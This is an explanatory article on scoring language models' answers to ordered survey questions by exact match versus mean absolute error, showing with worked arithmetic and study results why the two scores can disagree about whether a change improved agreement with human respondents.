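# Exact-match and ordinal-distance scoring of survey answers: when they disagree about whether alignment improved

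## Survey answers as a test of alignment, and the two ways to score them

Survey-based evaluation tests whether an AI language model shares human values, or can at least predict them. Researchers give the model a question from an opinion survey, have it choose one of the listed options, and compare its choice with what people answered. The options are usually ordered, for example from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Some researchers score the model's choice as right or wrong, while others count the steps between it and the human answer. The two scores sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether a change to a model brought its answers closer to people's.

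Many of the questions come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has interviewed representative national samples since 1981 and covers almost 120 societies. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, includes 97,220 interviews from 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science institute. An eighth wave began in January 2024, but studies published in 2026 that test models still use the seventh.

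Question 33 in the seventh-wave questionnaire of the World Values Survey is the statement "When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women". Respondents can agree strongly (coded 1), agree (2), neither agree nor disagree (3), disagree (4) or disagree strongly (5). Suppose a respondent disagrees. One model answers "disagree strongly", which overstates the respondent's opinion and is one step away. Another answers "agree strongly", which reverses the opinion and is three steps away. Exact match, the share of model answers that fall in the same category as the human answer, is zero for both models. An ordinal distance is any score that grows with the number of steps, so it gives the second model a larger error, three times as large if the score is proportional to the number of steps.

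A question of this kind, answered on a short ordered scale, is called a Likert item, after the American psychologist Rensis Likert. Strictly, a Likert scale is the sum or average of several items about the same attitude, usually eight or more. The distinction matters for scoring because errors can cancel in a sum. A model that answers one step too high on one item and one step too low on the next gets the total right without matching either answer. The scores defined below apply to single items.

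Whether counting steps makes sense depends on what the codes measure. Nominal codes only name categories, such as religious denominations. Ordinal codes also put the categories in order, but the gaps between them have no known size. With interval codes, equal differences between codes represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Exact match requires only that the codes name categories. Averaging the number of steps treats the codes as interval measurements, an assumption that psychometricians have long disputed for Likert items.

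### Reference answers and formulas

Every score compares the model's answer with a human reference answer, which can be one person's answer, a group's most common answer, or the group's whole distribution of answers. In the American data on question 33, as listed in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, 2,591 people gave a substantive answer. Of these, 122 agreed, 413 neither agreed nor disagreed, and 2,056 disagreed. A model that always answers "disagree" therefore matches 79% of individual respondents and the most common answer. It doesn't match the whole distribution, because it leaves out the fifth of respondents who answered something else.

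*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) builds the distribution by counting the respondents who chose each option and dividing by the total. Other studies compare the model with the group's average, which for the Americans is about 3.75 on the five-point coding. A model restricted to the printed options can never match that average exactly, so the comparison has to be scored by distance.

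For single answers the formulas are short. Let $y_i$ be the code of the $i$-th reference answer, $\hat{y}_i$ the code of the model's answer, $N$ the number of answers and $K$ the number of categories on the scale. Then

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

$$\text{normalised distance score} = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{K-1}$$

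The bracketed term in the first line is 1 when the two codes agree and 0 otherwise. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average number of steps between the model's answers and the reference answers, counting all steps as equal. Dividing by $K-1$, the largest possible distance, puts the third score between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the example above, the two wrong answers get normalised distance scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

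On a yes/no question an error can only be one step long, so exact match and the normalised distance score are the same number. On a longer scale the normalised distance score is always at least as high as exact match, because a wrong answer earns partial credit unless it and the reference are at opposite ends of the scale. A model that is one step off on every five-point item has an exact match of 0 and a normalised distance score of 0.75. The levels of the two scores are therefore not comparable, and a researcher can judge whether the scores agree only by checking whether they move in the same direction.

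Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) use both scores in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, calling them "hard similarity" and "soft similarity". They build on *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), by Badr AlKhamissi and three co-authors, which used a similar pair of scores to compare models with Egyptian and American respondents. Their 31 WVS questions have scales of different lengths, so Taday Morocho and colleagues divide each error by that question's $K-1$ before averaging. Only 22 of the questions are ordinal. Soft similarity scores the other nine as right or wrong, so the overall soft score is partly an exact-match score and is closer to the hard score than it would be on the ordinal questions alone. Taday Morocho and colleagues also acknowledge that equal steps are a coarse approximation for some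 items.

Small coding decisions can change the distances. The American file for question 33 contains only the codes 2, 3 and 4, which suggests that interviewers offered three answers, while the Jordanian file in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) has codes up to 5. If $K$ is the number of answers in the data, a one-step error loses half a point in the United States and a quarter of a point in Jordan. A researcher who used the questionnaire's five-point scale for both countries would halve the penalty for every error about Americans. Exact match has a problem here too. No American in the file answered "disagree strongly", so a model that chose it would be wrong about every American.

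The WVS codes "don't know" as −1, outside the scale, so subtracting the codes would put it five steps from "disagree", farther than any real answer can be. Taday Morocho and colleagues count any mismatch involving "don't know" as simply wrong. Others leave these answers out of the human data.

### What counts as an improvement

In this literature, "alignment improved" means only that a model scored closer to the same human data after a researcher changed something than it did before. The change may be a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person of a given age, religion or country; fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples; or a different decoding method, which is the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. A reversal occurs when the changed model is closer to the human answers by one score and farther away by the other.

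Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measure the distance between the model's answer and the human answers under a plain English prompt and again under a changed prompt, then subtract the second distance from the first. A positive result means the model's answer moved closer to the human answers. When they asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer, the average distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.073. They also record how far the answers moved in any direction, because answers can move without getting closer to the human ones. Prompting Qwen3-235B in the survey respondents' language, without naming a country, shifted its answers by 0.128 on average and left them 0.034 farther from the human answers.

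Decoding can matter more than the prompt. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, with random sampling over many runs. When the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its mean squared difference from average American answers was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling.

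Agreement with survey answers is also only one narrow sense of "alignment", which in AI safety usually means that a system does what its designers or users intend. Researchers who survey people assume that answers reflect behaviour. Libovický's example is a man who says that men should do a fair share of household labour and then votes for parties with a matching programme. That link is not guaranteed for a language model, which may endorse a value when asked about it but otherwise produce text with quite different values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), by Yan Tao and colleagues, likewise urges caution in generalising from survey answers to other uses of a model.

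GPT-5.4 got its best result when it was asked to predict other people's answers, and a good prediction is more evidence that a model knows about a country than that it shares the country's values. Agreement is also not always desirable. In a country where most people think men have more right to scarce jobs than women, a model improves its score under either method by agreeing. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether high alignment is good.

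### Which scores researchers use

Studies differ in how they compare model and human answers. Libovický's paper includes a table of 25 publications that used standardised surveys to evaluate values in language models, nine of them with WVS data. The table labels the measure each study used, and the counts by label are as follows.

| Measure named in the table | Studies | Does it matter how many steps apart the answers are? |
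|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | No |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 1 | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 1 | No |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | Yes |
| Mean squared difference | 3 | Yes, and long distances weigh extra |
| L1 (absolute) difference | 2 | Yes, if it compares answer scores |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | Indirectly |
| Fixation index | 1 | Not a step count; the index comes from population genetics |
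| None given | 9 | – |

Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon are nominal divergences, which compare two answer distributions category by category, so reordering the answers would not change the result. The Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. By this classification, seven studies used a measure that ignores answer order and seven used one that counts distance.

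At least two of the five "accuracy" labels are wrong, so the studies are not evenly split. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) put 94 WVS questions to GPT-4 models for 21 pairs of country and language. They counted an error when the model's answer differed from the national average by at least 50% of that average. This is a distance measure with a threshold. The threshold is odd because it depends on which end of the scale has the low numbers. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model answer of 5 against an average of 8 is off by 37.5% and passes. If the scale were numbered in the opposite direction, the same answer would be 6 and the average 3, a difference of 100%, which counts as an error.

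The other mislabelled study is *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). It combined 24 questions into six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, and computed a rank correlation between ChatGPT's six scores and those of each country. It also reports a share of identical answers, but only between ChatGPT's answers under one prompt and its answers under another. With both labels corrected and the rest taken at face value, five studies used order-free measures, eight used some form of distance and two used correlations.

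Recent papers still differ in which approach they use. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation, a nominal divergence, for unordered ones. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (August 2026) applies the Jensen-Shannon and chi-square divergences to both Likert items and unordered questions. Yet it summarises its Likert items by their medians, which are meaningful only if the answers are ordered.

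Beyond Libovický's table, other papers also use "accuracy" to mean different things. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) uses it for exact match. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which ran 19 studies on models set up to imitate particular people, defines it as 1 minus the mean absolute deviation divided by the range of the answers. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) uses the same formula for five-point ratings, dividing the mean absolute error by 4. A model that missed every five-point answer by one step would be 0% accurate by the first definition and 75% accurate by the other two.

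Several of these studies report more than one kind of score. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* adds a coarser accuracy that merges "strongly agree" with "agree" and also merges the two levels of disagreement, so "disagree strongly" would count as correct for the respondent who disagreed about scarce jobs. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* adds Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on whether the model ranks respondents in the right order. Studies that publish only one kind of score cannot show a reversal, even if their data contain one. Among the studies that can show one, Taday Morocho and colleagues report exact match and normalised distance for the same individual answers, while Libovický reports a squared distance and a nominal divergence for whole populations.

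## How exact matches can rise while the average error grows

Exact match depends only on how often a model's answer misses the reference answer, while mean absolute error (MAE) also depends on how far off the misses are. If a change to the model makes misses less frequent but increases their average distance from the reference answer by enough, MAE rises even though the model gets more answers exactly right.

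### Miss rate and miss size

Let the miss rate $m$ be the share of answers that differ from the reference answer, and let the miss size $s$ be the average number of steps among those misses alone. Exact matches add nothing to the total number of steps, so

$$\text{exact match} = 1 - m, \qquad \text{MAE} = m \times s$$

Suppose a researcher scores 100 answers on a five-point scale, changes the prompt, and scores the model's answers to the same questions again.

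| | Exact | Off by one | Off by three | Miss rate | Miss size | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| After | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.90 |

Exact match rises by ten percentage points, while MAE rises by half and the normalised distance score falls from 0.85 to 0.775. The miss rate fell by a factor of 1.2, so MAE would have stayed the same if the average miss had grown from 1 step to 1.2. It grew to 1.8. With the subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, a reversal of this kind occurs whenever

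$$m_1 < m_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s_1}{s_0} > \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

A model can also do the opposite, missing more often but by less, so that exact match gets worse and MAE gets better.

In the example, no answer was three steps off before the change, so at least 20 of the model's answers moved away from the human ones, and at least 10 began to match them exactly. Every reversal involves movement in both directions. If a change moves some answers closer and none farther away, exact match cannot fall and MAE cannot rise, because existing matches stay exact and no error grows.

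But exact match can miss such an improvement. Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, require that a score improve whenever some predictions move closer to the true category and the rest don't change. MAE meets this requirement, but exact match doesn't, because an answer that moves from three steps away to one step away still counts as wrong.

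Such reversals also occur in real data. In *THOR*, Fuchs and Keshet (2022) used neural networks to sort colour photographs into five decades, from the 1930s to the 1970s. On 250 test photographs, an existing method, CNN-POR, had an accuracy of 0.536 and an MAE of 0.848 decades. Their own method, THOR, had a lower accuracy, 0.488, but also a lower MAE, 0.720 decades, because its average miss was 1.41 decades, compared with 1.83 for CNN-POR. Decades are all equally long, so unequal steps cannot explain why the two measures disagree.

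The two scores ranked CNN-POR and THOR in opposite order in eight of ten comparisons across five datasets and two network designs. Fuchs and Keshet attribute the pattern to the loss, the penalty that training minimises. CNN-POR's loss includes a classification term, which favours accuracy, while THOR's loss penalises scores that fall outside the right interval on a line. These results compare two image classification methods, not one model before and after a change, but the arithmetic is the same for survey answers.

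### Counting cut-points

The number of steps between two answers is also the number of cut-points between them, where a cut-point is the boundary between two adjacent categories. A scale with $K$ categories has $K-1$ of them. On the question about scarce jobs, three cut-points separate "agree strongly" (code 1) from "disagree" (code 4). For a reference answer $y$ and a model answer $\hat{y}$,

$$|\hat{y} - y| = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \mathbb{1}\big[(\hat{y} > k) \neq (y > k)\big]$$

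Each term is 1 if either the model's answer or the respondent's, but not both, is above category $k$, and 0 otherwise. A miss means that at least one term is 1, and the distance is the number of terms that are 1.

The normalised distance score is therefore the model's average accuracy on the $K-1$ yes/no questions, while exact match is the share of answers for which the model gets all $K-1$ questions right. The 100 answers in the example contain 400 yes/no questions. Before the change, the model gets 60 of them wrong and scores 340/400 = 0.85. Afterwards, it gets 90 wrong and scores 310/400 = 0.775. Exact match still rises because the 90 errors fall in fewer answers than the 60 did, leaving more answers with no errors.

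Fuchs and Keshet describe a classifier, OR-CNN, that trains a separate yes/no classifier for each cut-point and predicts the category by counting the yeses and adding one. Merging categories removes the cut-points between them. For example, the coarser accuracy measure in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* keeps only the two cut-points around the neutral answer of a five-point item.

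When a question has two options, every miss is one step, so the two scores always agree about whether the model improved. With three options, they can disagree. For example, a model might get 4 of 10 answers right and miss the other 6 by one step, for an MAE of 0.6. After a change, it gets 5 right, misses 3 by one step and misses 2 by two steps. Exact match rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but MAE also rises, from 0.6 to 0.7.

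Exact matches and MAE can more easily rise together on longer scales. On a $K$-point scale, each miss is between one and $K-1$ steps long, so a miss rate of $m$ gives an MAE between $m$ and $(K-1)m$. A drop in the miss rate guarantees that MAE has not risen only if the new rate is at most $1/(K-1)$ of the old one. The miss rate must therefore fall to half or less of its old value on a three-point scale, a quarter or less on a five-point scale, and a ninth or less on a ten-point scale. In the five-point example, exact match would have to rise from 40% to at least 85% to guarantee on its own that MAE had not grown.

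### The best single answer when the truth is uncertain

One reason a model might miss less often but by more is that the two scores reward different answers when the model cannot be sure what a person will say.

Suppose that, given all the information the model has about a respondent, the probabilities of the five answers are 0.30, 0.05, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25. The model has to give one answer, and the table shows how each would score on average.

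| Answer given | Expected exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.30** | 2.05 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 0.20 | **1.35** | **2.45** |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.45 | 3.35 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 6.25 |

An answer's expected exact-match score is its probability, so the best choice is the most common category (the mode), which is 1 here.

The median minimizes expected absolute error. Moving the model's answer up one category brings it one step closer to every possible reference answer above it and one step farther from all the others, so the move reduces expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the current answer. In the example, 70% lies above category 1 and 65% above category 2, but only 45% above category 3, so the best answer is 3. Only 20% of such respondents give that answer, but it is on the more probable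 side of every cut-point and therefore has the fewest expected errors across the four yes/no questions.

The expected squared error of an answer $a$ equals the variance of the distribution plus $(a - \mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean, so the best answer is the one closest to $\mu$. The mean here is 3.05, so a model that must choose a printed option should again answer 3.

A model that switches from answer 3 to answer 1 for respondents like this raises its expected exact match from 0.20 to 0.30 and its expected error from 1.35 to 2.05. It misses less often (0.70 instead of 0.80), but its misses are much farther off (2.93 steps on average instead of 1.69). The model has neither gained nor lost information about the respondents, because its five probabilities are the same before and after the switch. Only the rule for turning them into an answer has changed.

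If the model instead samples its answer at random from the same five probabilities, its expected exact match is 0.235 and its expected error is 1.745. Both figures lie between those of the median and the mode, so switching from the median to sampling, or from sampling to the mode, also raises both exact match and error.

The scores conflict only when the mode and the median differ. A category with more than half the probability is always both the mode and the median. For a randomly chosen American answering the question about scarce jobs, "disagree" has a probability of 79%, so it is the best answer under either score. The scores can therefore conflict only when the distribution is divided or uncertain, and the conflict is largest when the most common answer is at one end of the scale and most of the others lie far from it.

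Distance scores pull predictions towards the middle of the scale, which Kandel (2026) calls "center-class hedging" in *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss*. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* that a model can reach a competitive MAE this way while misjudging people with extreme traits.

### Choosing the answer to suit the score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and for a one-word rating greedy decoding picks the most probable one. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that this common practice implicitly optimises exact match, even when the researcher then scores the answers by distance. In their example, a model rating a product review gives probabilities of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. Greedy decoding predicts five stars, but the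 median, three, has a smaller expected error (1.4 stars against 1.8).

Their remedy changes the decoding but not the model. They draw 16 answers from the model, give more weight to the more probable ones, and report the median if the score is absolute error or the mean if it is squared error. They tested the median on 1,500 Amazon reviews, using three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 to predict the number of stars. MAE fell from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model, from 0.301 to 0.285 for the middle one, and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest.

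These are reductions of about 4%, 5% and 1%, and they depend partly on the weighting. Without it, the largest model's median had an MAE of 0.298, slightly worse than greedy decoding. The benefit probably shrinks with model size because larger models' predicted ratings are less spread out, and the mode and median of a concentrated distribution usually coincide. The entropy of the predicted ratings, which measures this spread, was 1.064 for the smallest model and 0.361 for the largest. Lukasik and colleagues do not report exact match alongside these errors, so their results cannot show a reversal. If a model's probabilities were correct, the median could equal the mode's expected exact-match rate but not exceed it.

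*Tackling prediction tasks in relational databases with LLMs* (2024) also takes the median of a model's predicted distribution, because its benchmark scores numerical predictions by MAE. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean and the mode of a model's distribution when the model judges other models' responses. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Accuracy here is how often the judge picks the response that people preferred out of two, with half a point for a tie, so it differs from exact match on a rating. When Llama-3.1-8B rated each response separately and without written reasoning, its accuracy on one benchmark was 72.2% with the mode and 79.3% with the mean. Part of the mean's advantage arises because the mode gives whole-number ratings, which often tie.

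Training can also favour one score over the other. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the correct rating is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.8 is on 2 or on 5, although the expected absolute error is 0.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, see this as a reason to include squared error in training.

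Lukasik and colleagues note that cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so a model flexible enough to learn the true distribution needs only the right decoding rule. Real models make errors, though, and cross-entropy doesn't penalise distant errors more than near ones. The results also support changing the training. TRACT, which trains a judge on written reasoning and on the squared error of its average rating, reached a correlation of 0.650 with the reference ratings across four benchmarks, against 0.557 for standard training and decoding with reasoning.

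Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, extend this to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Their own TRACT model started with a correlation of 0.632, and rewarding exact matches raised it to 0.641. Their method, which instead rewards a small squared error, raised it to 0.679, while MAE fell from 0.813 to 0.697.

The change of score alone does not explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues applied a squared-error reward only to the final rating, the correlation was 0.634. Under this reward, a model that already gets most ratings right earns the same for a confident 5 as for an uncertain one. REAL computes its reward from the probability-weighted average, which might be 4.99 for the confident 5 and 4.70 for the uncertain one, so the model can still improve. The resulting model's predictions are also fractional,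 so exact match with a whole-number rating means little unless someone rounds them.

The most recent of these methods, *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026), predicts the number directly from a language model's internal representations, without a written answer. Su and Lease report a root mean squared error 19.7% lower than that of an earlier method that trains on squared error.

### Step-by-step reasoning narrows the answers

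A researcher may also change the answering pattern unintentionally. For example, asking a model to reason before it answers, in the hope of improving its judgment, can change how it uses the scale.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, asked models that process both images and text to rate, from 1 to 5, how morally acceptable an action is in the situation an image shows. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, rather than answering directly, the share of ratings in a model's two most-used categories rose from 59% to 76% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 63% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 67% to 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

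The models gave the same rating to more pairs of actions, and where the ratings differed, they put the pair in the right order about as often as before, so they did not become better at telling the actions apart.

The effect on MAE was mixed:

| Model | MAE, direct answer | MAE, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.345 | 1.392 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.425 | 1.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.575 | 1.625 |
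| Qwen3-VL | 1.474 | 1.466 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.425 | 1.375 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.477 | 1.351 |

All three models with the documented narrowing had a modestly larger error with reasoning, but narrowing does not have to increase the error. If a model concentrates its answers near the median of the human ratings, MAE tends to fall, but if it concentrates them on a common category at one end of the scale, exact match can rise while MAE grows. Park and colleagues score against the average of three people's ratings, which is often a fraction, and do not report exact match. Their results therefore show that the answering pattern changed, but not that exact match rose as the error grew.

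Wang and colleagues found a related effect within single judgments. When GPT-4o rated responses one at a time, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over ratings, on a scale normalized to 0–1, averaged 0.039 after reasoning and 0.103 without it. By the time the model gives its rating, its reasoning has settled on one line of argument, and the alternatives have lost most of their probability. The mean is then close to the mode, so taking the mean gives nearly the same answer as greedy decoding.

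To find out whether a reversal comes from the answering rule, a researcher can estimate the model's answer distribution before and after the change, then score the mode by exact match and the median by MAE for both versions. If both scores improve, the changed model predicts people better, and the original reversal came from the way it turned its probabilities into answers. For a model that reasons before answering, the researcher has to sample the whole response many times, because the probabilities at the end of a single chain of reasoning leave out other conclusions the model might have reached.

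## Reversals in predictions of individual people's answers

Taday Morocho and colleagues used both scores to test whether persona prompts bring a language model's answers closer to those of the survey respondents they describe. Two small open-weight models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, each answered 31 questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of about 2,350 Americans, giving more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

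Under the plain prompt, the model saw only the question and the answer options. Under the persona prompt, it also saw up to eight facts about the respondent: sex, age, education, employment status, occupational group, income level, religion and ethnicity. The plain prompt is the same for every respondent, so the model's answers to a question vary only through random sampling. Its exact-match score on that question depends mostly on how many Americans share its usual answer. With a persona prompt, the model could score higher by answering differently for different people.

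Hard similarity is exact match. Soft similarity is 1 minus the average error, and for ordinal questions the error is smaller the closer a wrong prediction is to the respondent's answer.

| Model | Hard, plain prompt | Hard, persona | Soft, plain prompt | Soft, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.627 | 0.627 |

For Llama, both scores fell slightly. For Qwen, hard similarity rose by 0.007 and soft similarity stayed the same to three decimal places. None of these differences is statistically significant, and Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that persona prompting brought no consistent overall gain.

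Qwen's result shows how a gain on one score can disappear on the other, though it is not a reversal because soft similarity did not fall. With the plain prompt, 60.9% of Qwen's answers were wrong and the average error across all answers was 0.373, so the average error among wrong answers was 0.612. With the persona prompt, 60.2% were wrong, with an average error of 0.620. This increase of about 1% in the average error of wrong answers was enough to cancel the gain in exact matches.

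The same thing happened to Llama on question 83, which asks how much confidence people have in the United Nations and offers four answers from "a great deal" to "none at all". The persona prompt raised hard similarity for both models but raised soft similarity only for Qwen. Taday Morocho and colleagues suggest that "unchanged or larger ordinal distances" on Llama's remaining mismatches offset its extra exact matches. Unchanged distances would not be enough to do this, so some of Llama's answers must have moved away from the respondents' answers while others moved onto them. The paper shows the results for single questions in a chart without numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the paper is right that exact matches alone can give an incomplete picture of an ordinal question.

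### Reversals inside subgroups

Taday Morocho and colleagues also score 46 subgroups, such as age groups and income levels. For Llama, the two scores moved in opposite directions in eight of them.

| Respondents | Number | Hard, plain | Hard, persona | Soft, plain | Soft, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 199 | 0.371 | 0.373 | 0.622 | 0.605 |
| Self-employed | 133 | 0.358 | 0.366 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
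| Two or more ethnicities | 84 | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.615 | 0.609 |
| Occupation not applicable | 775 | 0.362 | 0.365 | 0.614 | 0.609 |
| Atheist | 1,068 | 0.363 | 0.367 | 0.617 | 0.614 |
| Black | 206 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| Hispanic | 446 | 0.355 | 0.357 | 0.613 | 0.611 |
| Unskilled workers | 79 | 0.357 | 0.362 | 0.610 | 0.608 |

In all eight subgroups with reversals, the persona prompt produced more exact matches but a larger average error. Among the other 38 subgroups, both scores fell in 29 and rose in seven. In the remaining two, soft similarity fell while hard similarity stayed the same. The eight reversals probably share a cause. Across all respondents, the persona prompt lowered Llama's soft similarity by 0.009 but its hard similarity by only 0.004, so a subgroup that did slightly better than average could gain in hard similarity and still lose in soft similarity.

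The rises in hard similarity are small. The 199 high-income respondents account for roughly 6,200 answers, so a rise of 0.002 is about 12 more exact matches. For the self-employed, the rise of 0.008 is about 33 more in 4,100 answers. Soft similarity changed more, by 0.017 and 0.013 respectively. In both groups, the average penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.60 to 0.63.

None of the eight reversals involves a statistically significant difference. The reversals are also not independent, because the same person can be Hispanic, self-employed and on a high income. The models answered each question only once per respondent and prompt, with some randomness, and Taday Morocho and colleagues did not measure how much the scores would change in a second run. For Llama, they found a difference at the 10% significance level or better in only three subgroups: Jewish respondents, professional and technical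 workers, and people who had never had a job. Both scores fell in all three. The largest drop was among people who had never had a job, from 0.392 to 0.306 on the hard score and from 0.628 to 0.562 on the soft one.

The two scores can disagree about a subgroup even when they clearly agree about the whole sample. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) tested models on 9,961 surveys that baseball fans completed after games. Each fan had rated the overall experience from 0 to 10 and written comments. The models read only the comments and predicted the rating. All three researchers work at Dimension Labs, whose software ran the predictions.

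They began with GPT-4.1 and a generic prompt, then wrote a customised prompt that told the model to look first for an overall verdict, to weigh the good against the bad if there was none, and not to lower the rating much for a minor complaint. They also tried the customised prompt with two other models.

| Model and prompt | Exact match | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, customised | 39% | 1.22 |
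| GPT-4.1, generic | 36% | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.2, customised | 32% | 1.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, customised | 20% | 1.51 |

Both scores put the four set-ups in the same order overall. Hong and colleagues also split the results into 11 groups by the rating the fan actually gave. Comparing the customised GPT-4.1 set-up with each of the other three in each group gives 33 pairs of results. The scores disagree in nine of these pairs, three in each comparison.

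Among the 542 fans who gave a 6, for example, exact matches rose from 12.0% to 14.9% when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4.1, or about 16 more people, but the mean absolute error also rose, from 2.05 points to 2.34. The share of predictions within one point fell from 34.3% to 29.7%, and the average error among inexact predictions grew from 2.3 points to 2.7. The opposite happened among the 236 fans who gave a 0: GPT-5.2 had about two fewer exact matches, but its mean absolute error fell from 2.00 points to 1.67.

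These disagreements have little effect on the overall result because nearly a third of the fans gave a 10. In that group, the switch to GPT-5.2 cut exact matches from 67.9% to 49.6% and raised the average error from 0.42 to 0.63. All four set-ups tended to predict ratings that were too low, and GPT-5.2 did so more than GPT-4.1 with the same prompt. Generally lower predictions are more accurate for some unhappy fans but less accurate for happy ones, so the results for a single rating level are weak evidence of whether a model has become better at reading comments.

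### Smaller errors with fewer exact matches

In all the subgroup reversals for Llama, exact matches increased and so did the average error. Results for whole samples show the opposite pattern, with fewer exact matches and a smaller error. Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, predicted how 1,068 Dutch tenants answered five-point questions about energy-saving renovation, such as how much they cared about a warmer home.

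Xia and colleagues' personas describe tenants' attitudes as well as their circumstances. Each tenant received one of seven "barrier" profiles, such as "Financially Alarmed", and one of five "benefit" profiles, such as "Immediate Utility Seekers". GPT-3.5 answered without the profiles, then with them, and then with both the profiles and an instruction to reason briefly about burdens, uncertainty and personal gains. Two open-weight models always had the profiles and the reasoning instruction. The researchers tested these models without further training, after supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 real answers, and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several generated answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

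| Model | Version | Exact match | MAE (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No persona | 24.8% | 1.478 |
| GPT-3.5 | Persona | 31.3% | 1.086 |
| GPT-3.5 | Persona and reasoning | 30.9% | 1.034 |
| Ministral-8B | Untrained | 34.7% | 0.986 |
| Ministral-8B | Supervised | 37.0% | 0.896 |
| Ministral-8B | GRPO | 36.8% | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 33.2% | 1.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 33.8% | 0.978 |
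| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 36.4% | 0.869 |

Two of the six comparisons between successive versions are reversals. Adding the reasoning instruction to GPT-3.5 lowered exact match by 0.45 percentage points and the average error by 5%. For Ministral, GRPO's exact-match rate was 0.19 points lower than that of supervised fine-tuning, but its average error was 2% smaller. In both cases, the average error fell because the average miss was smaller, shrinking from 1.58 to 1.49 steps for GPT-3.5 and from 1.42 to 1.39 for Ministral. The share of predictions within one step of the tenant's answer also rose, from 71.7% to 73.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 76.1% to 76.7% for Ministral.

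The reasoning instruction given to GPT-3.5 included "stay neutral when information is unclear", which may explain the first reversal. Neutral is the middle of the scale, at most two steps from any answer. Xia and colleagues do not report how often each version answered "neutral", so this is a guess.

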